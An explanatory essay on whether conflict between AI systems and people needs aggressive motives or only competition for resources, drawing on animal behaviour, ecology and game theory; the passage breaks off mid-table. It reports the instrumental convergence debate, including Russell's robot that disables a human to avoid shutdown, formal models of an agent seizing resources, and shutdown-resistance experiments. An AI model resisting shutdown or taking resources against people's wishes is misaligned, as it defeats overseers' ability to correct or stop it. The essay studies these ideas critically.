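# Whether conflict between AI and humans requires aggressive motives or only competition for resources

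## What counts as aggression, competition and a test between them

An AI system could come into conflict with people because it was disposed to harm or dominate them, or only because it needed something they needed too. AI risk researchers disagree about whether a shared need would be enough on its own to cause conflict. Their disagreement continues an older one among biologists, psychologists and philosophers over whether animals and humans fight because of an inner drive or because they want the same things.

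In a simple case, a town and an AI system share a power line that cannot carry enough electricity for both. The system's operators have given it a long computation that finishes sooner with more power. The residents need heat and light. Neither side hates the other or would gain anything from the other's suffering. The system might run at night on whatever power the town leaves over, outbid the town, or cut it off. The residents might ration their use, make a deal, or shut the system down. What would have to be true for one side to attack the other?

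### Aggression, motive and emotion

Aggression is behaviour that harms or threatens a rival, whatever the attacker feels. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, adopted a similar definition for a practical reason. *The ethological approach to aggression* (1980), an editorial in *Psychological Medicine*, explains that they would have preferred to group together acts that share a cause in the brain, but they usually had to classify behaviour before anyone knew its causes. The editorial uses the ethologist Robert Hinde's definition, "behaviour directed toward causing physical injury to another individual".

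The editorial acknowledges that defining aggression by effect can group together acts with different internal causes. A rat killing a mouse looks like a rat fighting another rat, but the two acts may involve very different processes inside the animal. Hinde left out predation and warfare between groups for that reason. The broader definition makes it possible to compare a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a piece of software, but similar damage is not evidence of similar mechanisms.

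Psychologists have often defined aggression partly by its motive or the feeling behind it. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression*, a medical review, collects several such definitions. One requires an attack to be "affectively driven", or driven by emotion. Another separates hostile aggression, which is motivated by anger, from instrumental aggression, which causes harm but may involve no anger or even intent to harm. If only the emotional kind counted, a machine without feelings could not be aggressive, whatever it did to a town's power supply, and the definition alone would settle whether conflict requires aggression.

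An aggressive motive is a disposition to harm or dominate others that operates even when it brings no other gain. Examples are rage, spite and a drive for status. One way to detect such a motive is to remove whatever else the attacker could gain and see whether the attacks continue. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* describes experiments in which males of one laboratory strain learned to press a lever for the chance to attack another mouse. About 19% chose the attack over food and kept seeking it when punished. The experimenters often supplied smaller, younger opponents, and such studies frequently drop the 20–30% of mice that show no aggression, so the figure may not describe mice in general. The experiments do show that aggressive motives exist and vary a good deal even within one strain.

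Aggression varies in how much emotion it involves. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* contrasts "hot-blooded" reactive aggression, an angry outburst at provocation or frustration, with proactive aggression, which is relatively unemotional, often planned, and aimed at benefits such as money or power. The same person can show both. Anger can also bring benefits, as when an animal flies into a rage at a thief and keeps its food. So a machine's lack of anger would not by itself show that it had no reason to attack.

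### Two kinds of competition

Exploitation competition means harming a rival only by using up a resource that both need. Interference competition means harming a rival directly, by attack, poison or exclusion, to get or keep the resource. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* (Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst, 2016) illustrates the difference with squirrels. They compete by exploitation when each simply eats the nuts it finds, leaving fewer for the rest, and by interference when one guards a productive tree and drives the others off.

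Exploitation can be deadly without any aggression. *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* (Bakkeren, Piskovsky and Foster, 2025) describes an experiment in which two harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* together kept a disease-causing strain from colonising mice, though neither could do so alone. The two strains consumed the sugars that the invader needed, and it starved. An AI system that bought up all the electricity on the line could likewise harm the town without any hostile act.

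The distinction matters for remedies too. Where squirrels compete by exploitation, more nuts help everyone. Where one large squirrel hoards most of the nuts, more nuts mostly mean a larger hoard. Holdridge and colleagues looked for this effect in *Colpidium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, by growing it at five densities and two levels of food. They described its feeding rate with the formula

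f(R, C) = aRCᵐ / (1 + ahRCᵐ)

in which R is the amount of food, C the density of consumers, a the rate of attack on food and h the time needed to handle it. The exponent m measures interference. At m = 0 only the food supply matters, and at m = −1 what matters is the amount of food per consumer. As the tubes became more crowded, the average estimate of m moved from −0.24 to −1.03, while the food level had no detectable effect on it. In the most crowded tubes, extra food made little difference to growth.

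*Colpidium* has no known weapon, and the interference probably came from cells bumping into each other and blocking the way to food. Such collisions count as interference in ecology, but they are not aggression in any useful sense, so the experiment is not evidence that crowding makes creatures attack. It does suggest that the form competition takes can depend on how often rivals get in each other's way, and that a second power line would not necessarily end a dispute over the first.

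### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, which in his English meant distrust, makes them attack for safety, because a neighbour who might strike first is dangerous even if he has done nothing yet. Glory makes them fight for reputation, and Hobbes thought they could do so even over "trifles", such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

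Of gain, fear and glory, only glory is an aggressive motive. Someone who attacks for gain has no reason to do so once there is an easier way to get the goods, and someone who attacks from fear has no reason to once the danger has gone. An AI system that shares a power line with a town might cut the town off to get more current, or disable the town's controls because it expected the residents to switch it off. Either act would be aggression, even if the system felt no hatred or pride.

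Glory, however, is a mixed case. Hobbes wrote that people who feel undervalued try to extort more respect from those who despise them "by damage; and from others, by the example". Fighting to set an example can be partly a way to stay safe, since a reputation for hitting back may deter the next attacker. The aggressive motive in glory is the wish to stand above others when doing so brings no other benefit.

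Hobbes thought competition was enough to cause conflict where no shared authority kept the peace. He wrote that two men who want the same thing and cannot both have it "become enemies". This is easy to read as a claim about all competition, but he was describing people with "no common power to keep them in quiet". Two people in a town who want the same house do not normally fight over it, because there are courts and police.

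### A drive that builds up, or a response to costs and benefits

The best-known argument that aggression is an inner drive came from the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz, whose book on the subject appeared in German in 1963 and in English three years later. Lorenz thought that aggression arises spontaneously, and that an animal with no suitable target for it will sooner or later attack an unsuitable one. *On Aggression* (1967), a largely admiring review that shares the book's title, retells his example of aquarium fish. A mated pair harasses every other fish in the tank. The owner removes the victims, and a few days later finds that the male has torn his mate to pieces. If a second pair is kept behind a glass partition, each fish threatens its neighbour and leaves its mate alone. Lorenz also recommended harmless outlets for people, such as sport.

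If Lorenz was right, it would matter a great deal whether machines have an aggressive drive, because a creature with that drive would stay aggressive even if every cause of quarrel were removed. Without the drive, a creature would have no pent-up aggression to release.

The physiology did not support him. In *That Old-Time Aggression*, Scott (1968) compared anger with hunger. The body uses up blood sugar, and this leads by known steps to a readiness to eat. Scott found no similar internal change that would build up anger. The brain can prolong and magnify a reaction to a blow, but the blow has to come from outside. Scott argued that fighting is an emergency reaction, and that it is hard to see why natural selection would favour a store of energy that pushed an animal into needless danger.

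Later brain research suggests the same. Early experimenters had found that dogs and cats with the upper brain removed flew into rages, sometimes without provocation, which seemed to show an aggressive drive released from control. Hillman (2013), in *Cost-benefit analysis*, points out that these spontaneous rages often had no particular target and that some animals even attacked themselves. Such rage does not help an animal win food or mates. Hillman proposes instead that animals have a network for aggression that the rest of the brain recruits when a fight looks worthwhile, using much of the same circuitry that weighs other costs and rewards. This weighing can be inaccurate, because a rival's interest in a prize or the effort already spent on winning it can make the prize seem more valuable.

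Part of Lorenz's picture still holds. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* reports that animals of several species attack less and less after repeated fights, then become ready to fight again after a peaceful interval, much as appetite returns after a meal. Isolation also makes many animals more aggressive, from crickets to mammals, but the reason is disputed. Motivation may accumulate, but the 1980 editorial suggests that isolated animals lose their habituation to company, and *Isolation Associated Aggression* attributes the effect to recovery from earlier defeats. On balance, the evidence suggests that most fighting is a response to circumstances and that some animals also have an appetite for it.

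The cost-benefit view raises a puzzle of its own, which is why animals that compete so much fight so little.

### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses follow from these distinctions, all about aggression rather than harm in general. If starving a rival by eating the food first counted as conflict, competition would be sufficient for conflict by definition.

| Hypothesis | What it implies for the power line | What would refute it |
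|---|---|---|
| Necessity: conflict requires an aggressive motive | The AI system will not attack the town unless it has a disposition to harm or dominate | A contestant that kills over a resource and has no aggressive motive |
| Sufficiency: competition alone produces conflict | Once the line cannot supply both, someone will attack | Contestants that need the same scarce resource, could attack, and do not |
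| Conditional sufficiency: competition produces conflict only under further conditions | An attack depends on things such as the likely cost, the other side's defences and the chance of a deal | Fighting that stays the same whatever the conditions |

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) relies on the necessity hypothesis when it claims that nobody need worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity, because the desire to dominate is typical of creatures that evolved by natural selection. The mice that work for a chance to attack show that an aggressive motive can produce aggression when there is no prize. This does not support the hypothesis, because competition for a prize might still produce aggression without that motive.

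Killing by competitors that cannot feel is much better evidence. Bacteria poison each other, and nobody supposes that they are angry. A defender of the necessity hypothesis can reply that anger was never essential, and that a bacterium's toxin is a built-in disposition to harm. Removing the rivals tests this reply. Gorter, Tabares-Mafla and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition*, grew a toxin-producing bacterium through ten transfers to fresh plates. Populations that grew without a rival lost some of their ability to inhibit other strains. This is what one would expect if the ability lasts only while it gives the bacterium a net benefit, and it fits badly with a disposition to harm for its own sake.

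The same experiment weakens the case for the sufficiency hypothesis. Gorter and colleagues also grew the bacterium alongside each of three rival strains. Its ability to inhibit the rival increased with one strain, stayed the same with another and decreased with the third. The presence of a rival clearly did not determine the result, though the study was exploratory and did not establish why the results differed between rivals.

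Cases where competitors remain at peace are a more direct test of whether competition is enough to cause conflict, but they are easy to misread. Bakkeren and colleagues explain that species of bacteria often live side by side because they specialise in different nutrients. Their peace is weak evidence because they largely no longer compete. A fair test needs two parties that want the same scarce thing and have the means to attack. To learn whether competition is enough only under certain conditions, the most useful evidence comes from comparing the same contestants under different conditions. Scott gives a rough example in baboons. Strangers put together in the London Zoo fought violently, while wild troops on the South African plains controlled their fighting through a settled order of rank. The capacity for violence was presumably the same in both places.

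### Evolved, trained and instructed agents

The cases that bear on these hypotheses involve very different kinds of agent. Evolution shaped the behaviour of bacteria and chimpanzees over many generations, as the variants that left more offspring became more common. A developer trains an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it scores better on a chosen measure. An instructed agent takes its goal from a written request. The usual example is a language-model agent, a language model that chooses actions in an environment, such as moves in a simulation or commands on a computer. Such an agent has also been trained, so its conduct reflects both the request and its training.

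A finding about one kind of agent may not hold for another, because agents become cautious about injury for different reasons. An animal that fights recklessly tends to die without young, so caution spreads. A trained agent learns caution only if losing a fight lowers its score. An instructed agent may be cautious because the request mentions the danger or because of its training, and a change of wording might alter its behaviour. When a language model attacks in a simulated war, the cause could be the stakes, the way the researchers described the scene, or habits picked up from human writing about wars. Little can be inferred from such a result about bacteria, or from bacteria about how often a language model would attack.

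The boundaries are also debatable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that AI is the opposite of selfish because developers select it for usefulness. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that when people select an AI system for being more competitive, the process can easily be read as natural selection, and that nearly all industrial AI development fits this description. Which account is more accurate depends on why developers keep some systems and discard others.

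Some findings from biology also apply to machines. If a bacterium can kill a competitor without feeling anything, then killing does not generally require feeling, and anyone who thinks it does for machines needs a separate reason. Reasoning about what an agent could gain or lose also applies, but only as far as the agent responds to those losses. The fear of death that restrains an animal would not restrain a system that loses nothing when someone switches it off.

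## The dispute over whether machines need a drive to dominate

A system that loses nothing when switched off seems to have no reason to fight for its survival. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI is very unlikely to take over the world by accident, because nothing has given it the urge to.

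### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence provides the means, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction and built them into the nervous system as instincts. AI systems have no such history, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. They think people expect clever machines to seek power because humans descend from often violent primates, among which intelligence was key to social dominance.

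Zador and LeCun compare species to argue that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

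The comparison between male and female elephants shows that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. It is weaker evidence that fighting requires a special drive, because males also have more to gain from fighting. A male that keeps losing may father no calves, while a female has nothing comparable at stake. Testosterone may help prepare males for contests worth winning. If so, the hormone and the incentive occur together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

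The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case in 2015, arguing that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence in general, and that a machine could be superb at solving problems without wanting to overthrow its makers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) count him among those who see no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around human safeguards.

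In a later social media post reported by The Decoder, LeCun again accused people of equating intelligence with dominance, and pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. By early 2026 he and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, disagreed about whether AI systems should have goals at all. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes an account of Bengio's position at a summit in Delhi, which was that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give it dangerous drives and desires. LeCun wants systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of air travel.

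Bengio's worry does not require anyone to build in a drive to dominate. An ordinary goal might be enough.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would come to share certain instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve other goals. The systems would try to stay in operation, keep their current goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only purpose is to make paperclips. It would have reason to prevent its own destruction, because fewer paperclips would exist without it, and to turn as much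 matter as it could into paperclips.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses a smaller example: a robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone has switched it off. When LeCun posted his article on Facebook, Russell replied with a version of the example written as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

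Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and a human will switch it off on the way with probability q. The robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the human alone, and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the human, assuming that pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever q is above zero. Russell stressed that this result requires no "hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

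Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, repeat the argument on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee waits for a gap in the traffic because being hit by a truck would stop it from finishing the errand. Survival instincts produce that caution in humans, but planning can produce it too. They point out that a chess program can crush an opponent without feeling competitive. They apply the same reasoning to matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, and argue that the danger comes from an AI taking resources, whatever its reason.

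Russell's example refutes the claim that an attack always requires an aggressive motive. It does not show how likely such an attack is, because he chose a world in which disabling a person has no penalty and the machine's only goal is coffee. Most of the Facebook argument was about what happens when those conditions change.

### What LeCun and Zador replied

Suppose pressing the button reduces the robot's payoff by c, which covers the risk of retaliation and any penalty its designers attach to harming people. Pressing then yields 1 − c, and the robot presses only if c is smaller than q. Several replies to Russell amount to reasons to think c would be large.

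LeCun raised five objections to the argument that a machine could be dangerous without a drive to dominate. First, a coffee-fetching robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Third, they would have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards if unforeseen problems arose. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. Fifth, a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

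Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from robots built to protect people. An all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch and leave everybody alive. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to prevent.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans, which live mostly alone, would try to dominate each other. Orangutans are a poor test of this claim because an animal that rarely meets its neighbours gains little by dominating them. According to his own article, male orangutans sometimes fight when they do have something to gain.

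LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, and he took this as evidence that people correct bad objectives when side effects appear. Russell replied that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only fools would do. The episode supports both of them, since Facebook chose a bad objective but could correct it because its software had no way to resist. Correction may not stay this easy, because a system that plans ahead may have an instrumental reason to keep its current goal.

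Summing up, Bengio thought the dispute was essentially about whether people can deal with value misalignment, the gap between what a machine pursues and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving this problem, while Russell might not be. He also worried that someone greedy or foolish would release a dangerous system no matter how good the available safeguards were.

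LeCun's claim that essentially no AI system was autonomous is now out of date. His reason was that each system was trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language-model agents that plan how to reach a user's objective and revise the plan as results come in.

In his article, LeCun implied that a machine without a drive to dominate would have no reason to attack. On Facebook he made a different argument, that designers would build in safeguards that remove the reason or ensure the machine would lose more than it gained by acting on it. He may be right, but peace would then depend on those safeguards rather than on the machine's lack of aggression.

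### An agent that takes what it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model to test the hope that a powerful AI system with no interest in humanity would simply leave people alone. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and some actions are possible only with certain resources. An action can change a region's state and can use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a separate score for each region:

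U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Now suppose that the agent could extract resources from a region to which it is indifferent, that the extraction pays for itself, and that the proceeds would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes something from the region. Partial concern may not protect it. Let u be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without outside resources, U* the score it can reach with them, and Δ the most that the region's own condition can add to or subtract from the total. The agent still takes something whenever

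U* > u + Δ

Their toy "Bit Universe" makes this easy to calculate. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximize the number of 1s in the regions it values. If it values a workshop of four 0s but not a town of four bits, it can burn two of the workshop's bits to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the whole town instead, it can flip all four workshop bits and score 4. Concern for the town worth 1 point would not stop it from taking something, because leaving the town alone would give it only 2 + 1 points.

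The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing will think them trivial. They are useful mainly because they make the assumptions explicit. The agent is a perfect maximiser that foresees the results of every plan. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model represents damage to the agent only crudely. The model treats people who might resist as part of a region's behaviour, which the agent can predict. It is therefore informative about a very powerful agent facing people who cannot surprise it, but much less informative about a fight between near equals.

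Within those limits, the result implies that an advanced AI would still have reason to take the Earth's energy even if it found plenty in space, contrary to the common hope that it would then ignore the Earth. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the agent would leave this uncollected only if the effort of collecting it outweighed the benefit.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the designers, who have to set the weight the agent gives to the human region and could set it high. Resources would then flow towards people. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it does not fully answer the concern, because an agent can value a region highly without valuing what its inhabitants want. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values the town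 highly fills it with 1s, whether or not the residents would like that.

### Displacement without a contest

Nothing in the model requires the agent to fight anyone, just as the gut bacteria that starved an invader did not have to fight it. The standard description of how one population displaces another is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s:

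dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

N is the size of each population, r its maximum growth rate, and K the number that the habitat can support when the other species is absent. The coefficient α₂₁ measures how much room one member of species 1 takes from species 2, compared with one of species 2's own members, and α₁₂ measures the reverse. Species 1 excludes species 2 when both of these hold:

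K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and α₂₁K₁ > K₂

The first condition means that a few members of species 1 can multiply in a habitat full of species 2, and the second means that a few members of species 2 cannot multiply in a habitat full of species 1.

With K₁ = 1,000, K₂ = 600, α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 0.8, the first condition holds because K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂, which is 300. The second holds because α₂₁K₁ is 800, which is greater than K₂. Once species 1 has filled the habitat, it uses as many resources as 800 members of species 2 would, but the habitat can support only 600 of them. If r₂ is 0.3 a year, the last few members of species 2 decline by about 10% a year until none remain. If α₂₁ were 0.4 instead, as might happen if the two species ate different foods, both would survive, with 875 members of species 1 and 250 of species 2.

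The coefficients do not distinguish interference from exploitation, so one species can exclude the other without attacking it.

People have displaced other species on a large scale, mostly without hostility. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, ranked changes in land use, which cause habitat loss, as the most damaging pressure on nature on land and in fresh water since 1970. Direct exploitation, such as hunting and logging, ranked second there and first in the sea, where it mainly means fishing. The order is different for past extinctions. In *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions*, Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016) found that introduced species were the most common threat associated with vertebrate extinctions since 1500.

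A farmer can drain a marsh without any hostility toward the frogs, which cannot organise a defence. People facing displacement by an AI system could respond by building another power station, passing a law or cutting the cable, and each of these would change coefficients that the equations hold fixed. Displacement becomes a contest when the losing side resists, and the other side has to decide whether to use force only at that point.

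### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

Critics of the instrumental-goals argument accept that resources are useful but dispute that an agent will therefore pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. An agent has to weigh what it would take to get something, the chance of failure and whatever else it could be doing. A robot sent to buy milk as quickly as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to accumulate resources.

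Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. For any two options, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When a decision has more than two options or several stages, he finds three tendencies: the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its desires as they are (in many decisions), and acts that lead to more choices later. He finds no general tendency to gather resources or stay alive. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the second tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

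The third tendency, to keep choices open, can be strong. Suppose someone offers the agent a different prize on each of five days, and it may take only one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has an 80% chance of turning down the first. But the same tendency can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face another choice. An agent with random desires will probably choose the roulette.

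The roulette result depends on a setting in which safety closes off later choices, whereas usually death does. Gallow also allows the agent to have desires about everything that happens along the way, so it may prefer calculating digits of π to seizing a power station. Assigned goals tend to be narrower. A robot asked to get coffee will choose its means only by what works, unless it has also learned to care how it gets the coffee. Gallow's proofs do not rule out instrumental pressure in such an agent, but they show that the pressure comes from particular goals in particular situations, not from rationality alone.

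Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often run together: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help him achieve his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that slight misalignment is not enough to support the third claim, since a system that valued green tea a little too highly would count as misaligned. As a small test, he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

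That answer is evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if it had the means and an incentive to cause harm. Experiments on agents that obstruct people test this more directly, but they are also disputed. One interpretation, published by Human Progress, is that resistance to shutdown is a kind of role-play that changes with the wording of the task.

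Thorstad is right that the third claim needs far more support than the first. But his argument does not rule out smaller conflicts, since a system could cut a town's power for an afternoon without wanting control of humanity.

The argument's predictive value also depends on how powerful the agent could become. Tarsney proves that some forms of power are useful to most agents with random goals, but also that their choices can't be predicted in every situation from a single ranking of power. This is because an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the ability to bring about the few good ones. The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because almost every agent would want that if it had to give up little enough to get it. Tarsney thinks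 instrumental convergence may have fairly little predictive value in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options.

Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If everyone ordering a pizza would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person's power depends at least partly on another's lack of it.

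### Avoidance and mutual benefit

Some optimists expect powerful AI systems and people to end up avoiding or helping each other, as many species do. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch there. People keep bees, swim away from jellyfish and ignore most plankton. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Waser (2008), who argues that cooperation is itself useful for most goals, and Tipler (2015), who argues that resources are too plentiful for AI to bother with ours.

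Counting peaceful relationships in nature overstates the case for peaceful coexistence. Most of them, like that between people and plankton, are weak tests because the species barely compete, as with bacteria that live on different nutrients. The count also leaves out pairs in which one species has already eliminated the other. Indifference can also cause harm, as when people clear a rainforest and destroy the habitat of animals they have no hostility toward.

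Greater ability could make people easier for a machine to remove, but also easier to avoid or help, so its choice would depend on which option uses the fewest resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade as long as it gained more from trading than from taking, and they think this is a reasonable expectation while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A deal may be better for both sides than a fight, but it is safe only while neither side could do better by breaking it. The wolves, for example, could eat a young gelada on any given day, but they seem to hold back because an attack would lose them access to the rodents.

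## The Hawk–Dove game and why animals limit their fights

The wolves that spare young geladas seem to have something to lose by attacking, and the same may be true of animals that hold back against rivals of their own species. In many kinds of snake, males wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Arabian oryx have such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The biologists Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, found such limited fighting puzzling because winners gain mates or territory and so leave more offspring, which ought to favour deadly weapons and a readiness to use them.

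The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Lorenz held this view, and a book review in the London Review of Books retells his example of a cichlid fish that is ready to bite while its rival is still displaying side-on, but stops its thrust before its teeth touch. But a fish willing to bite would win more contests and have more young, which would inherit the habit even if it harmed the species. The reviewer thinks Lorenz probably exaggerated how common restraint is. Some animals, such as certain fig wasps, fight to the death, but many species clearly limit their fights.

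### Five ways to fight

Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to find out whether restraint could benefit the individual. Two equally able animals take turns. At each turn an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then always retreats. Winning is worth 60 points, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. An animal that avoids serious injury also gets up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest. The points stand for reproductive success. The animals follow one of five strategies:

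- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, and stops only when it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats.
- Mouse never uses them, and retreats at once from an opponent that does.
- Bully attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then hits back.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent does not hit back.

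The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table shows the average score of each strategy along the top against each strategy on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
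| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row shows how the five strategies score in a population made up almost entirely of the strategy on the left. Among Hawks, a Hawk loses 19.5 points per contest while a Mouse gains 19.5 by running away, so Mice would spread. Among Retaliators, a Hawk loses 18.1 points and no strategy scores more than the Retaliators' own 29.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population follows it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

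E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The second condition covers an alternative strategy that does equally well while it is rare but worse once it is common enough to meet its own kind. Retaliator technically fails this test against Mouse, because the two strategies never attack each other and each scores 29 against itself and the other. Mice could therefore accumulate by chance. Once they exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators become the main type, because probing is advantageous against an opponent that will not hit back. Whether Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators are the main type, most of the population fights with restraint.

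Restraint succeeds in the simulation because reckless animals provoke retaliation, while an animal that retreats unhurt can try for another mate later. Maynard Smith and Price showed that large changes to these conditions reverse the result. If a single dangerous move injures the opponent 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first is an advantage and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also does best if retreating is as damaging as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal whose whole reproductive success depends on one battle.

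Even the original payoffs allow outcomes other than restraint. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, report a correction by Gale and Eaves, who found that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. Using the payoffs in the table, Hawks and Bullies both score roughly 20.4 in a population of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, while Mouse scores 19.5 and the other two strategies do much worse. The mathematician Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found the same stable mixture after adjusting the game so that small changes in the payoffs would not alter its results. Animals with the same weapons and the same prizes could therefore end up restrained or violent, depending on how their ancestors behaved.

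### The Hawk–Dove game

The Hawk–Dove game reduces the simulation to two strategies. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Let V be the value of the disputed resource and C the loss from serious injury. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or losing C. Two Doves settle the dispute without injury, and each has an even chance of getting V.

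| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
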